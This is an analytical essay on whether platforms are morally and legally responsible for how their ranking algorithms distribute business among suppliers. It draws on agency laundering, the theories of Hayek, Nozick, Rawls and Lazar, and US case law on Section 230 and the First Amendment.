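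For a ranking, the argument depends on who can notice a mistake, judge whether it matters and correct it. When a food critic wrongly pans a restaurant, readers can compare the review with others, and the editor can print a correction. If a secret formula ranks the curry house fortieth, customers will not notice that anything is missing, and the owner cannot tell whether the formula has made a mistake. The company has made its own staff the only people who can find, judge and correct mistakes, so in Martin's view it cannot say that it merely supplied a tool.

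Cato Unbound's *Fairy Dust, Pandora's Box… or a Hammer* (2017), a reply to the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, argues that algorithms are morally neutral. It gives matrix multiplication and a program that plays checkers as examples of algorithms with no moral content. On this view, any moral weight comes from how people use an algorithm, and using one makes a decision neither more nor less serious. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that every algorithm contains a moral dilemma, but it does not excuse the delivery company, which uses its algorithm to send orders to some restaurants instead of others. If using an algorithm does not make a decision less serious, the company is as responsible for its ranking as it would be if employees had applied the same rule by hand.

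A harder problem for Martin is that companies can give people a role with little real power. The delivery company could add a button for sorting restaurants by distance and say that customers are now in charge, even if few of them press it. It could also employ support staff who can read the owner's complaint but cannot change the ranking. Rubel and colleagues discuss Ben Wagner's work on people in partly automated systems who have responsibility but little power to act, and Madeleine Elish's term for the person who takes the blame for such a system, a "moral crumple zone". Martin's argument can accommodate these cases if what matters is the part people can really play, which depends on their time, information and authority as well as on whether they have a button.

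### "The algorithm decided"

A company can also do wrong in the way it talks about its algorithm. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, after the practice of mixing illegal money with honest takings to hide where it came from. In their definition, an agent *a* launders its agency through *b*, which may be a person, an organisation or a process, when all five of these conditions hold:

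1. *a* is morally responsible with respect to some domain *X*;
2. *a* ensures that *b* has some causal responsibility with respect to *X*;
3. *a* ascribes morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, to *b*'s actions, either openly or by implication;
4. through conditions 2 and 3, *a* obscures the extent of its own causal responsibility with respect to *X*;
5. because of condition 4, *a* fails to account adequately for events in *X* for which it is morally responsible.

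Suppose the owner of the curry house asks why it fell in the ranking, and the company replies that the algorithm decided on the basis of relevance. The company is responsible for how its site orders restaurants (condition 1), and it uses the algorithm to help do this (condition 2). "Relevance" sounds like a neutral measurement (condition 3), which hides the company's decision to define it as the likelihood of an order (condition 4). The owner therefore never hears why the company chose that definition (condition 5). The reply could count as agency laundering even if it is true.

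The company could instead have said that it changed the objective in March because customers were cancelling slow deliveries, and that the curry house takes 48 minutes on average. The owner would lose just as many orders but would have an explanation to dispute. Avoiding agency laundering is therefore close to a process duty, which a company can fulfil without changing who gets the orders.

The ride-hailing company Uber, for example, prompts drivers to work when it predicts high demand and therefore higher "surge" fares. If enough drivers respond, supply catches up with demand, and some drivers arrive to find only ordinary fares. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick said of surge pricing, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues reply that Uber defined surge periods, built the payment system and sent the prompts that made the higher fares less likely.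 They classify this as agency laundering. They do not apply the term to Uber's reminders that a driver is close to a daily earnings goal, because Uber openly described those as a way to encourage driving.

Delegation is not always suspicious. Rubel and colleagues imagine a head of department who wants to abolish a subject and launders the decision by appointing a committee of the subject's known opponents, then telling protesters that the committee decided. A head who appoints a committee out of a sincere belief in democratic government has to explain only the decision to delegate, even if the result is easy to predict. Similarly, a platform may adopt an automatic rule to stop employees doing favours for restaurants. Yelp could give that reason for not letting its staff override its review software, but it would still have to account for the signals it chose for the software.

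Critics can object that condition 1 assumes platforms are responsible for the distribution of business. A company that denies this will say that it had nothing to launder. Rubel and colleagues answer a similar objection about Facebook's advertising system, which suggested audiences to advertisers and helped reporters posing as advertisers to reach antisemites. They say that the condition requires only a general responsibility for the area, and that Facebook already acted as though it had one by restricting some advertisements. Platforms that remove fake reviews and sell places on the page are in much the same position. This makes them answerable for how they rank, but whether they must also produce a particular distribution is a separate question.

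Agency laundering also bears on the supposed responsibility gap. Rubel and colleagues argue that a manufacturer may be laundering its agency if it decides to sell a learning machine without testing it properly, then tells an injured customer that nobody could have predicted what the machine would do. They leave open whether real responsibility gaps exist and whether a company can launder its agency without meaning to.

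Publishing the code would not necessarily solve the problem either. The ethicist Deborah Johnson argues that discussions of algorithms focus too much on their opacity. She sees accountability as a social practice that needs people who must answer, forums in which they do so, and shared norms. The curry house's owner could read all of the ranking code and still have nobody who was obliged to answer questions about it.

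### Intended, foreseen and foreseeable losses

"Nobody chose this" can mean several things. A company intends an effect if the effect is its goal or a means to its goal. It foresees an effect if it expects the effect and goes ahead anyway. An effect is merely foreseeable if nobody at the company thought of it but a careful team would have.

If the delivery company changes its objective to drive slow restaurants off the site, it intends their losses. If it wants quicker deliveries and expects slow restaurants to lose orders, it foresees their losses but does not intend them. If it never considers slow restaurants, although it could have found the problem with a day's work, their losses are merely foreseeable, and the company may be negligent. Some effects, such as those that depend on an unexpected reaction from suppliers, are not foreseeable.

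Tabelog's 2019 formula change falls into more than one of these categories. Kakaku.com intended to lower the chains' scores, since by its own account it did so to make scores more accurate. It may have foreseen that the chains would lose customers without intending it, or it may not have thought about it.

In many areas of ethics, philosophers hold that intended harm is harder to justify than harm foreseen as a side effect (the doctrine of double effect). The doctrine works less well for business, where companies try to take customers from their competitors every day and usually do nothing wrong. An intention behind a ranking is objectionable because of its particular aim, such as punishing a restaurant for also using a rival delivery service.

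*Taming the Golem* (Tene and Polonetsky, 2017) draws a related distinction between "policy-neutral" and "policy-directed" algorithms, and argues that companies should prominently disclose important criteria that reflect an unexpected policy. A rule that marks down chains but exempts family restaurants and fast-food outlets seems to be such a criterion. The distinction is harder to apply to a ranking based on likely orders. That ranking singles out no group, but it favours restaurants that are already popular, and the company could have chosen a different one. Calling it neutral might also discourage the company from finding out whom it affects.

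A careful team should foresee more as knowledge spreads. Since Salganik and colleagues published their music-market experiments, a company that counts past sales in its ranking can hardly call the resulting concentration a surprise, though it may not know in advance how large it will be.

### Keeping the design after measuring its effect

Platforms can also measure a ranking's effects by experiment, as Expedia's randomly ordered hotel searches show. A company can give a randomly chosen half of its customers the old ranking and the other half a new one, then compare the results.

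Suppose the delivery company runs such a test. Customers who see the old ranking place 100,000 orders, 12% of them with restaurants in their first year. An equal number of customers see the new ranking and place 102,000 orders, 8% of them with first-year restaurants. Under the new ranking, first-year restaurants get 8,160 orders instead of 12,000, a loss of 3,840, while older ones gain 5,840. If the company then keeps the new ranking, it has chosen this result.

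The company now knows what it didn't know before, and it has control over the result because the old ranking still exists. The problem of many hands is also easier to solve, because someone received the figures and someone approved the launch. Even if the original design was an innocent mistake, keeping the new ranking is a separate decision with its own date and reasons.

The decision may still be justified. Customers placed 2,000 more orders, perhaps because they found food they liked better, and the company may have good reasons to prefer that result. The company also foresaw the loss to new restaurants but did not intend it. Still, it must now justify accepting that loss. If it could have prevented most of the loss by reserving a few high places in the ranking for newcomers, with little harm to customers, it also needs a reason for not doing so.

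Ignorance excuses a company only when it is reasonable. Otherwise, a company could avoid responsibility for its effect on new restaurants by never measuring it. A company that tests every change for its effect on revenue already has the order records it needs to work out the effect on suppliers, so not checking is a choice. A small booking site with no testing system and little data has a better excuse.

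The test measures averages, so it would strengthen a complaint on behalf of new restaurants as a group more than a complaint by any one of them.

### What customers, reviewers and suppliers contribute

Customers help the company produce the distribution, because the algorithm learns from their clicks and orders. But a customer who orders from the first restaurant on the list has almost no control over the distribution and no way of knowing how one order affects it, so blaming that customer for the curry house's losses would be unreasonable.

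Reviewers have more influence over particular restaurants. An honest reviewer who disliked a meal has done nothing wrong, even if the restaurant loses business because of the review. Someone who invents a case of food poisoning knows which restaurant will suffer and intends that harm, so that person meets the conditions for moral responsibility more clearly than the platform does.

A supplier who buys fake reviews to move up the page bears some responsibility for the business that honest suppliers lose as a result. In that respect, somebody did choose the outcome. But the platform may still be responsible too. Rubel and colleagues argue that advertisers and users who behave badly on Facebook are responsible for what they do, but that this does not settle whether Facebook is responsible as well. A platform's responsibility for cheating depends on how easy its formula makes it to cheat, and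 on what the company does once it knows.

Blame seems out of place for some effects, because many people produced them while doing nothing wrong. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about such cases in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006) and *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), using the example of clothing made in sweatshops. Young thought they did not fit the usual "liability model", under which finding a guilty party absolves everyone else. In Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. People can have this forward-looking responsibility without deserving blame.

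People's shares of responsibility differ, and Young suggested considering their power over the structure, the privileges they gain from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to act together. The delivery company has by far the most power, because it can change the ranking algorithm's objective. Restaurants that have been at the top for years benefit from the structure, and could at least not lobby against a trial period for newcomers. New and low-ranked restaurants have the greatest interest in change. Young included the victims of injustice among those responsible for ending it, so these restaurants would share responsibility too, and could perhaps act through a trade association that bargains with the company. Customers might only need to look further down the list now and then.

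In a foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, Martha Nussbaum objected that Young was too lenient, because people who have a responsibility to change something and do nothing year after year eventually deserve blame. Young's model can accommodate this objection if neglected responsibilities can become faults, although Young was reluctant to say so. The model would then treat a company that keeps ignoring its own test results much as the liability model would.

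A more specific difficulty is that one company writes the formula that turns clicks into exposure on its site, whereas no single company designed the global clothing trade. If the delivery company told the curry house's owner that responsibility lay with millions of customers and reviewers, it could be using them to hide its own part in the result. Young's model fits best where no formula would help, such as when most people in a town don't like curry. It also applies only to unjust structures, and a restaurant can lose half its orders without suffering an injustice.

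## Do suppliers who lose out have a complaint of justice?

Every business loses customers, usually without any injustice, as when a better bakery opens across the street. Suppliers who lose out on a platform have to show that their case is different. The economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Robert Nozick each gave a reason for thinking they can't.

### Hayek's market without a distributor

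In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek argues that only human conduct and the results people intend can be just or unjust. Nobody intends the pattern of incomes that a market produces. It comes from the decisions of millions of people, each acting on facts that most of the others don't know. Hayek concludes that the pattern is neither just nor unjust, and that calling it unjust is nonsense, like speaking of "a moral stone".

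Hayek thinks even the word "distribution" is misleading, because it suggests that somebody hands out the shares. He compares the market to a game of skill and luck, in which players can insist that nobody cheats but not that the results are just. Undeserved losses also have a use, because people learn from prices and incomes what work others want from them. A baker with no customers, for example, learns to bake something else or close the shop. Suppliers also have no right to a buyer for their products, since nobody has a duty to buy them.

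This account is convincing for two bakeries on a street. But Hayek admits that many market results would be very unjust if someone had deliberately allocated them to particular people, and a platform looks much more like someone who allocates. In *Lecture I*, the political philosopher Lazar (2024) describes the markets that platforms run as "quasi-markets", structured mainly around their designers' intentions and interests.

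### Writing the rules and choosing the winners

Hayek's theory contains a reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* uses the example of language to explain that a spontaneous order results from many people's actions but not from anyone's design. Hayek thought an order could be spontaneous even if somebody had designed all its rules, because what happens under the rules depends on facts the designer doesn't know. The inventor of chess decided how a bishop moves but not who would win each game. Similarly, the food-delivery company that ranked restaurants by likely orders didn't know about the hill that slowed the curry house's couriers.

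However, Hayek also distinguishes between two kinds of rule. The rules of a spontaneous order, such as contract law, serve no particular purpose and apply to anyone, whereas the rules of an organisation serve the results its leaders want. A ranking formula resembles both. It applies to every restaurant on the site, and the company doesn't tell restaurants what to cook. Unlike contract law, though, it serves one company's goal. The company chose the formula to get more orders, tests it against that goal and replaces it when another formula does better.

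The comparison with chess also fails once the company has measured a new formula's effects. In the earlier example, the company learned from a test that its new ranking would cut first-year restaurants' orders by almost a third. If the organisers of a chess league knew that a rule change would reduce newcomers' wins by a third, they could hardly say that they had only written the rules.

Distinguishing exposure from business resolves much of the disagreement. The company distributes exposure by deciding which restaurants appear first, and customers then decide whom to pay. Hayek's argument applies to the customers' choices but not to the company's ranking.

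Hayek says that if a human agency did distribute something, justice would require it to follow a uniform principle, such as merit or need, and to give equal shares wherever that principle didn't justify a difference. In the earlier example, seller A's chance of making a sale to a customer who looked was only 0.01 higher than seller B's, yet A got about 61% of the exposure. If the principle is merit, such a small difference hardly justifies that share. By Hayek's own standard, B might therefore have a complaint about exposure, though not about sales.

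Hayek might well have rejected this use of an argument that concerned the distribution of income across a whole society. The platform could also say that its principle, "best match first", is uniform, and that B isn't the best match. Hayek's critics have pressed the question of whether a uniform principle can still be unjust. In *The Independent Review*, Haeffele and Storr argue that a thorough critique of social justice has to address the claim that injustice results when the rules of the game predictably favour some players over others.

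### Reputation systems that favour the established

Online reputation systems have several such rules. *On the ethical and political agency of online reputation systems* (Wilson and De Paoli, 2019) cites an experiment on eBay in which the same seller offered the same items under an established name and a new one. The items sold for about 8% less under the new name. Another eBay study found that a seller's first negative rating hurt sales more than later ones did, that further negative ratings then came more quickly, and that sellers with poor reputations were more likely to leave.

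Some of this disadvantage comes from buyers, who have good reason to be careful with strangers. But the freelance marketplace Fiverr added to it. Wilson and De Paoli report that Fiverr gave extra services to sellers with high reputations, which made new and occasional sellers likely to fall further behind. That effect was predictable and follows directly from a rule the company wrote.

Wilson and De Paoli argue more generally that reputation systems have what they call political agency, because the design of a technology makes some conduct easy and other conduct hard. The usual design lets people collect points, compete for them and judge others publicly, but it often gives those others no chance to explain a poor score. They conclude that such systems bring the values of a competitive market into every site that uses them, whether or not those values suit the site.

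This argument is weaker for suppliers than it appears, because Wilson and De Paoli accept that a market view of reputation may be fine, even desirable, on a trading site. A restaurant can't object that Tabelog makes it compete with other restaurants, since it was already competing with them. It has a better objection if customers gave it low ratings the week its kitchen flooded and it had no way to explain. That complaint is about process, and a right of reply would answer it without redirecting any customers.

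### Nozick's free exchanges

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick assumes that people can come to own things justly, and that if they freely give or sell what they own, the new owner holds it justly too. It follows that any distribution that arose by such steps from a just starting point is just, however unequal it is. This argument doesn't depend on the absence of a designer. In Nozick's example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. Since each fan chose to pay, nobody has a complaint about the result.

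Many libertarians therefore reject the idea that justice requires any particular pattern of distribution. According to Tomasi's *Free Market Fairness*, orthodox libertarians consider it a moral error even to propose one.

A platform could use this argument with some confidence. It owns its website, and diners choose where to spend their own money. The company's design of the list matters no more than the design of the arena where Chamberlain played.

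The argument still allows complaints about fraud and broken promises. If a platform sells the first place on the page and labels it "best match", it deceives customers, and a supplier who loses business as a result can object on grounds that a libertarian should accept. A supplier can also object on such grounds if the platform breaks its terms with them.

It is harder to say whether suppliers freely accept those terms when most of their customers use one platform. Nozick thought that a person with few options still chooses voluntarily, provided that the people who narrowed the options acted within their rights. Many philosophers doubt this about a worker who must take the only job in town or go hungry. A hotel that must accept a platform's terms or lose half its guests is less desperate than that worker, but it has more at stake than Nozick's basketball fan deciding whether to spend 25 cents.

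### Rawls's institutions and Katell's reputations

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that justice applies first to the basic structure of society. He meant the major institutions, such as the constitution, the legal system and the economy, that distribute rights, duties and the benefits of cooperation. These institutions shape people's prospects from birth, and people can hardly avoid them. Rawls argued that their rules should be ones people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. He thought such people would insist on equal liberties and fair opportunities, and would accept economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst off.

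Rawls partly agrees with Hayek here. Hayek quotes him as saying that it is a mistake to select particular distributions as just, and that if institutions meet the right constraints, people may accept whatever distribution results. Hayek had "no basic quarrel" with this. They disagree about how much the rules must do for the people who fare worst under them.

Katell extends Rawls's theory to reputation. Rawls counted self-respect among the primary goods, the things that any rational person wants whatever else they want. Self-respect depends on other people's respect, so Katell argues that everyone needs a minimum of good standing. Katell also includes private institutions such as lenders and insurers in the basic structure, because they too open and close off options in daily life. Their standards help decide people's reputations and are hard to escape. Such coercive power must be justifiable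 to those who live under it.

Katell concludes that the rules behind such reputations must be just, and that the people judged must have recourse, meaning a way to understand and contest a decision. The idea of recourse comes from Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano, and Katell illustrates it with a loan. Someone who can't get a loan also loses whatever it would have paid for. Likewise, a restaurant that loses its place on the page loses customers and the reviews they would have written.

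The argument works better for freelancers and small owners than for large companies, which have no self-respect to injure. Katell thinks people owe one another this minimum of respect before any question of merit arises. Because this respect is the same for everyone, it can't entitle one restaurant to more bookings than another, or to any bookings at all. Fair rules and recourse amount to non-discrimination and process duties.

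Rawls's own principles might go further and require a fairer distribution of business, but they apply to a society's institutions taken together. A country could satisfy them by taxing successful restaurants and supporting people whose businesses fail, without changing any rankings. A complaint that the worst-off suppliers earn too little is therefore mainly a complaint against legislators.

### Power that nobody authorised

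Lazar is more concerned with the platform's power to decide suppliers' shares of business than with the shares themselves. For Lazar, one person has power over another if they can shape the other's prospects, options, beliefs or desires. By that standard, a platform has a great deal of power if its search algorithm can determine whether a business succeeds or fails.

Critics, brokers and matchmakers have always had power over the people they connect, but only over a limited number at a time. Laws and languages affect everyone, but no individual can change them at will. A platform can affect as many people as a law does, and the company that runs it can change it as freely as a broker changes how he works. Lazar imagines Iago, who destroys a marriage in Shakespeare's *Othello* with false stories, as the go-between in billions of relationships at once.

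Power over others puts their freedom at risk, places them in an unequal relationship and reduces their control over the terms on which they live together. Lazar accepts that such power can still be justifiable, and even necessary, but sets three tests for it when it amounts to governing, which means deciding, applying and enforcing the norms of a community:

- What is the power for? Its ends must be good ones.
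- How does the ruler use it? The procedures must be transparent and consistent, and people must be able to hold the ruler to account and to resist.
- Who holds it? The ruler needs authority, which in Lazar's view must come from the community through democratic procedures.

If platforms govern their suppliers, good results are not enough to justify what they do. Lazar makes this point about the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's decisions about users' posts. The Board's decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but Lazar thinks it has no authority to govern because Facebook itself chose to create it.

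The restaurant at the top of the list has the same complaint as the one at the bottom, since the company has power over both. Lazar therefore gives suppliers a reason to demand a say in the ranking, but not to demand a larger share of the business. But if the restaurants already on a site could vote on its ranking formula, they might well choose one that kept newcomers out.

A platform could also appeal to a footnote in which Lazar says that some people properly have sole authority over a particular domain. The questions of who decides and how then have trivial answers, because that person decides however they like. A company might say that its own website is such a domain. Lazar doesn't explain where these domains end, so some examples may help.

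### A shopkeeper, a critic, a marketplace and a credit bureau

A shopkeeper who puts one brand of jam at eye level and another by the floor affects how much each sells. A critic who reviews one restaurant and ignores its neighbour also affects how much business each gets. Few people would think the shopkeeper or the critic owed anything to the brand or restaurant that lost out. The table compares these two cases with an online marketplace that dominates its trade and with a credit bureau, which collects people's financial records and reports on them to lenders.

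| | Share of the market | Ease of leaving | Dependence for a livelihood | Invited reliance | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | Usually small | Easy: sell through other shops | Usually low | Only if the shop promised a place | Shelves are visible |
| Restaurant critic | One opinion among several | Impossible to avoid a review | Usually low | Readers rely on the critic; restaurants need not | Critic gives reasons |
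| Dominant marketplace | Most of the trade | Possible, but at the cost of most sales | Often high | Both customers and suppliers | Formula partly hidden |
| Credit bureau | A few firms cover nearly everyone | Practically impossible | High: loans, housing, some jobs | Lenders and landlords | File open to inspection, scoring formula hidden |

Nozick's argument is sensible for the shopkeeper, who owns the shelves and deals with willing suppliers. It is less convincing for the credit bureau. As Katell points out, people in the United States enter the bureaus' files by doing ordinary things such as taking out a phone contract, without agreeing to be assessed. A person who then can't rent a flat has made no free exchange with the bureau that could justify the result.

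Katell's argument applies easily to credit bureaus, but it can't rest on inescapability alone, because a restaurant can't opt out of a critic's bad review either. The difference is that the critic gives reasons, readers know they are reading an opinion, and the next customer may have read a different critic or none. The shopkeeper would be in the wrong under Lazar's argument if a footnote didn't exempt people's own domains, so Lazar needs to explain when a shop becomes too important to count as its owner's own domain.

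Suppliers are hurt when they have nowhere else to find customers, and market share matters mainly as a sign of this. The only shop in a remote village has all of the local trade, but where it puts the jars barely matters to a jam-maker who supplies fifty other villages. Hayek's defence of market results also assumes some competition. He traces this defence to late medieval thinkers who held that justice required only competitive prices, free of "fraud, monopoly and violence".

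So how easily a supplier can leave matters more than the platform's size. If a supplier can easily move to another platform, a low rank is like a poor offer that the supplier can turn down. A seller that gets 80% of its orders from one marketplace doesn't have that choice. Restaurants on review sites may not even be able to withdraw.

Dependence makes a loss worse, but doesn't show that anybody did wrong. A café might get half its customers from a bus stop outside the door. If the bus company moves the stop, the café may close, but the company hasn't treated it unjustly. The owner would have a much better case if the bus company had persuaded them to open there a month earlier.

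Suppliers can have a complaint simply because a platform invited them to rely on it in this way. Suppose a marketplace tells sellers that next-day delivery will improve their rank, and one of them spends $20,000 on a storeroom. A month later the marketplace drops delivery speed from its formula without warning. Hayek recognises claims against people who have voluntarily taken on obligations. Nozick would accept a claim for breach of a promise, if the marketplace made one, and Rawls gives weight to expectations that people form under public rules. The seller can have a grievance even if the marketplace is small, but can at most claim proper notice or some of the $20,000, because nobody promised to keep the formula forever.

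Secrecy prevents suppliers from finding out whether they have some other complaint, such as a broken promise or a rule aimed at them, though it doesn't itself take business away from anyone. Tabelog's worry about manipulation is a better reason to hide the exact weights than to hide a whole criterion, such as whether a restaurant belongs to a chain.

A marketplace is in these respects more like the credit bureau than the shopkeeper if suppliers can't afford to leave it and it encouraged them to build their businesses around it. A delivery app with a tenth of a city's orders is more like the shopkeeper, even if it uses the same algorithm.

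### Does the best restaurant deserve the most customers?

Suppliers often feel that they deserve business in proportion to their hard work and the quality of what they offer. If they are right, a platform that sends customers elsewhere deprives them of something they are due.

But markets have never rewarded suppliers in proportion to their quality. If everyone in a village can compare two bakers and slightly prefers one, that baker may sell all the bread while the other, who is almost as good, sells none, even without an algorithm. People also disagree about quality. A curry that is perfect for one diner is too hot for another, and Hayek argues that a service has value only to particular people, not to society as a whole.

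Hayek also argues that a market pays people for what their work is worth to others, which may have little to do with their effort or needs. He thought it unfortunate that so many people defended markets by saying that markets reward the deserving, since those who were equally able and failed would find this a bitter irony. Platforms that present their rankings as a measure of quality invite the same reaction from equally good suppliers who rank low.

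But suppliers can make a more modest claim, based on the rules the platform announces. In Rawls's account, when public rules entitle people to something for acting in certain ways, those who act accordingly can legitimately expect to receive it. A sprinter can't complain if the organisers of a race choose a marathon over 100 metres, but every runner can complain if the organisers move the finishing line during the race.

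In the earlier example, seller C was the best match of the three but never overtook A, which had a bonus for past sales. C can reasonably complain if the platform says it puts the best match first. If the platform says it lists bestsellers first, C was unlucky but can't say that the platform misled anyone. Hayek offers some support for such a bonus. He argues that it is in the general interest to presume that people who have succeeded before will succeed again, even where luck played a large part. That presumption is less persuasive when the platform produced much of the earlier success, as it did for A.

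The barbecue chain that sued Tabelog is a less clear case. It could not legitimately expect its score to stay the same, because the site regularly recalculates scores. It had more reason to expect that its score would depend on what diners thought of its food and service, and that Kakaku.com would tell it if being a chain also began to count.

### The claims of customers and of the platform

Customers use a ranking to find something good, so a platform that helps weaker suppliers may leave customers worse off. How much they lose depends on how different the suppliers are. Suppose the platform alternated A and B in first place, so that each got half the exposure. For every 1,000 customers, B would make about 90 more sales, while total sales would fall by one or two. If B's chance of making a sale were 0.40 instead of 0.80, the same policy would reduce total sales by 46, because many customers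 would look at an offer that didn't suit them.

Customers' interests are therefore a strong reason not to give very unequal suppliers equal exposure, but hardly a reason against sharing exposure between suppliers who are nearly the same. They can also count against the platform's own choices, as when Amazon puts a more expensive advertised product above the leading unpaid ones, which may leave both customers and the displaced sellers worse off.

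The platform has a claim to freedom as well. A guide can list only vegetarian restaurants without wronging steakhouses, or prefer small, cheap places without wronging grand hotels. A company should be able to decide for itself what is worth recommending, and to try new ways of ranking without asking every supplier for permission. If it had a duty to distribute business in a particular way, it could be forced to recommend restaurants it thinks are worse, which few people would want to impose on a critic.

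This freedom carries less weight when a company presents its list as a measurement of quality instead of its own taste, because that gives customers and suppliers a standard to hold it to. The same is true when suppliers have no good alternative. Suppose A and B both depend on a marketplace they can't afford to leave. The marketplace knows that B is almost as good as A and that alternating them would make almost no difference to customers, but it still puts A first every time. B can't claim a particular number of sales, because customers remain free to choose A. But B can fairly ask why it never gets a turn at the top, and a quality difference of 0.01 is a poor reason.

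## Does the law treat a ranking as the platform's own act?

Seller B can fairly ask why a marketplace never gives it a turn at the top, but a court may never reach that question. If B sued in the United States, the platform could argue that it merely publishes other people's information, and rely on a federal statute known as Section 230. Or it could argue that the ranking is its own opinion, and rely on the First Amendment. These defences seem to contradict each other, and American courts disagree about when a platform can use either. In the European Union, the question is whether a platform that ranks other people's content is still neutral towards it. In June 2026 the EU's highest court held that a platform is not neutral if its algorithm decides the order of the content.

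### Other people's information

In 1995, a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the next year. The statute forbids courts to treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A service therefore has a defence, even if it knows about the problem, when someone else provided the information and the claim would hold the service liable for publishing it. If a diner falsely writes on Yelp that a restaurant gave them food poisoning, the restaurant can sue the diner but not Yelp, even after telling Yelp that the review is false.

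A score is a harder case, because no reviewer wrote it. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the owner of a locksmith business argued that Yelp's star rating was Yelp's own statement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed because Yelp had only combined its users' ratings. In *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google* (2019), locksmiths complained more directly about lost business. They accused Google, Microsoft and Yahoo of filling search results and maps with fraudulent competitors, who took customers from honest firms. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that Section 230 barred the claims, even though the companies had turned the fraudsters' addresses into pins on a map.

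Tabelog's 2019 formula change would test this reasoning. Diners supplied the ratings, but Kakaku.com decided to mark down chains. If the barbecue chain had sued in California, it could have argued that the 0.2-point drop in its score was information Kakaku.com itself had provided.

The leading case on when a service helps to create content is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people renting out rooms with people looking for them. It required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to decide which listings each user saw. The Ninth Circuit held that a service loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done so by asking those questions and building its search around the answers. It kept its protection for what users wrote in an open-ended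 comments box.

Four years later the same court held that American housing law did not cover the choice of a roommate, so Roommates.com won the case despite having lost the protection of Section 230. The test is also of little use to a restaurant whose only complaint is that it ranks fortieth, because a platform cannot contribute to unlawful conduct if none has occurred.

### The ranking as an opinion

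The First Amendment restricts government, including courts that award damages, so a private company can use it as a defence. Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, a 2026 request for the Supreme Court to hear a Nevada case, relies on *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). In that case the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The Court treated decisions about a paper's size and content as part of its editorial judgement. A law that entitled suppliers to a place on a platform's page would look much like Florida's.

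A federal judge in Oklahoma held in *Search King v. Google* (2003) that the First Amendment protected Google's ranking of a website. Search King arranged advertising on websites with a high PageRank, the score Google used to measure a page's importance. After Google lowered the PageRank of Search King's own site, Search King sued for interference with its contracts. The judge assumed that Google had acted deliberately but dismissed the case, reasoning that a PageRank was an opinion about a website's significance and could not be proved false. Search King objected that a mathematical formula is objective. The judge answered that the result could be subjective even if the process was objective. The Tokyo High Court later took a similar view of Tabelog's scores, describing them as subjective in origin.

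*Search King* is one trial judge's decision and does not bind other courts, though a federal court in Florida reached a similar result in 2017 about websites that Google had removed from its search results. The reasoning in *Search King* protects a score because nobody can prove that a restaurant deserves 3.6 instead of 3.4. It gives less protection to what a company says about the score, such as a claim that payment does not affect ranking, because a supplier can prove that claim true or false.

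The Supreme Court came closest to addressing this question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. A majority still said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts by its own standards. Meta quotes the majority as protecting choices about "what third-party speech to display and how to display it".

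It is doubtful that this helps a shopping or delivery site much. The majority expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and give people what they seem to want. The food-delivery company that puts first whatever each customer is likely to order comes close to that description. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether such an algorithm expresses any idea. The majority also said the laws might apply to Etsy's display of customer reviews and to the running of Uber, but did not decide whether the First Amendment protects those activities.

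Not every arrangement of commercial offers counts as protected editing, either. Meta cites *Pittsburgh Press* (1973) for the Court's remarks on editorial judgement, but the newspaper lost. The Court let the city stop it from sorting job advertisements into columns for men and women.

### Both defences, one or neither?

If a ranking is the platform's own expression, it may not be information "provided by another". The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, drew that conclusion in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok had recommended a video of a choking challenge to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. The judges reasoned from *Moody* that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not bar her mother's claims. They did not decide whether TikTok was liable. In a footnote, they suggested that the answer might have been different if the girl had searched for the video.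 This matters for platforms because many customers find suppliers by searching.

The inference in *Anderson* is open to question because one act can be both expression and the publication of someone else's information. An editor who chooses letters for the letters page expresses a view of what deserves attention, but the letters are still the readers' words. Meta makes a related argument from the phrase "publisher or speaker" in Section 230. It says that "publisher" would add nothing unless it covered decisions about presentation as well as the words themselves. Meta also points out that Congress defined the protected services to include providers of software that can "filter", "choose" or "organize" content. That is good evidence that Congress expected protected services to sort content. It is weaker evidence that Congress wanted to block every claim about how they sort it, because the definition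 determines who can use the defence rather than which claims it defeats.

A New York appeals court took almost the opposite view from *Anderson* in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Buffalo. Lindley's opinion for the court in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) reasoned that platforms always have at least one defence, because a social-media feed either publishes other people's content, in which case Section 230 applies, or is the platform's own editorial speech, in which case the First Amendment does.

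In April 2026 the Nevada Supreme Court allowed the state's claims against Meta to proceed, holding that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protected the company from them. The state sued over features of Instagram, Facebook and Messenger that it says make young people spend more time there, including endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, notifications and posts that vanish after 24 hours. The court reasoned that Section 230 did not apply because the state was attacking Meta's design rather than the content of anyone's posts, and that the First Amendment did not apply because the design features were not expressive enough.

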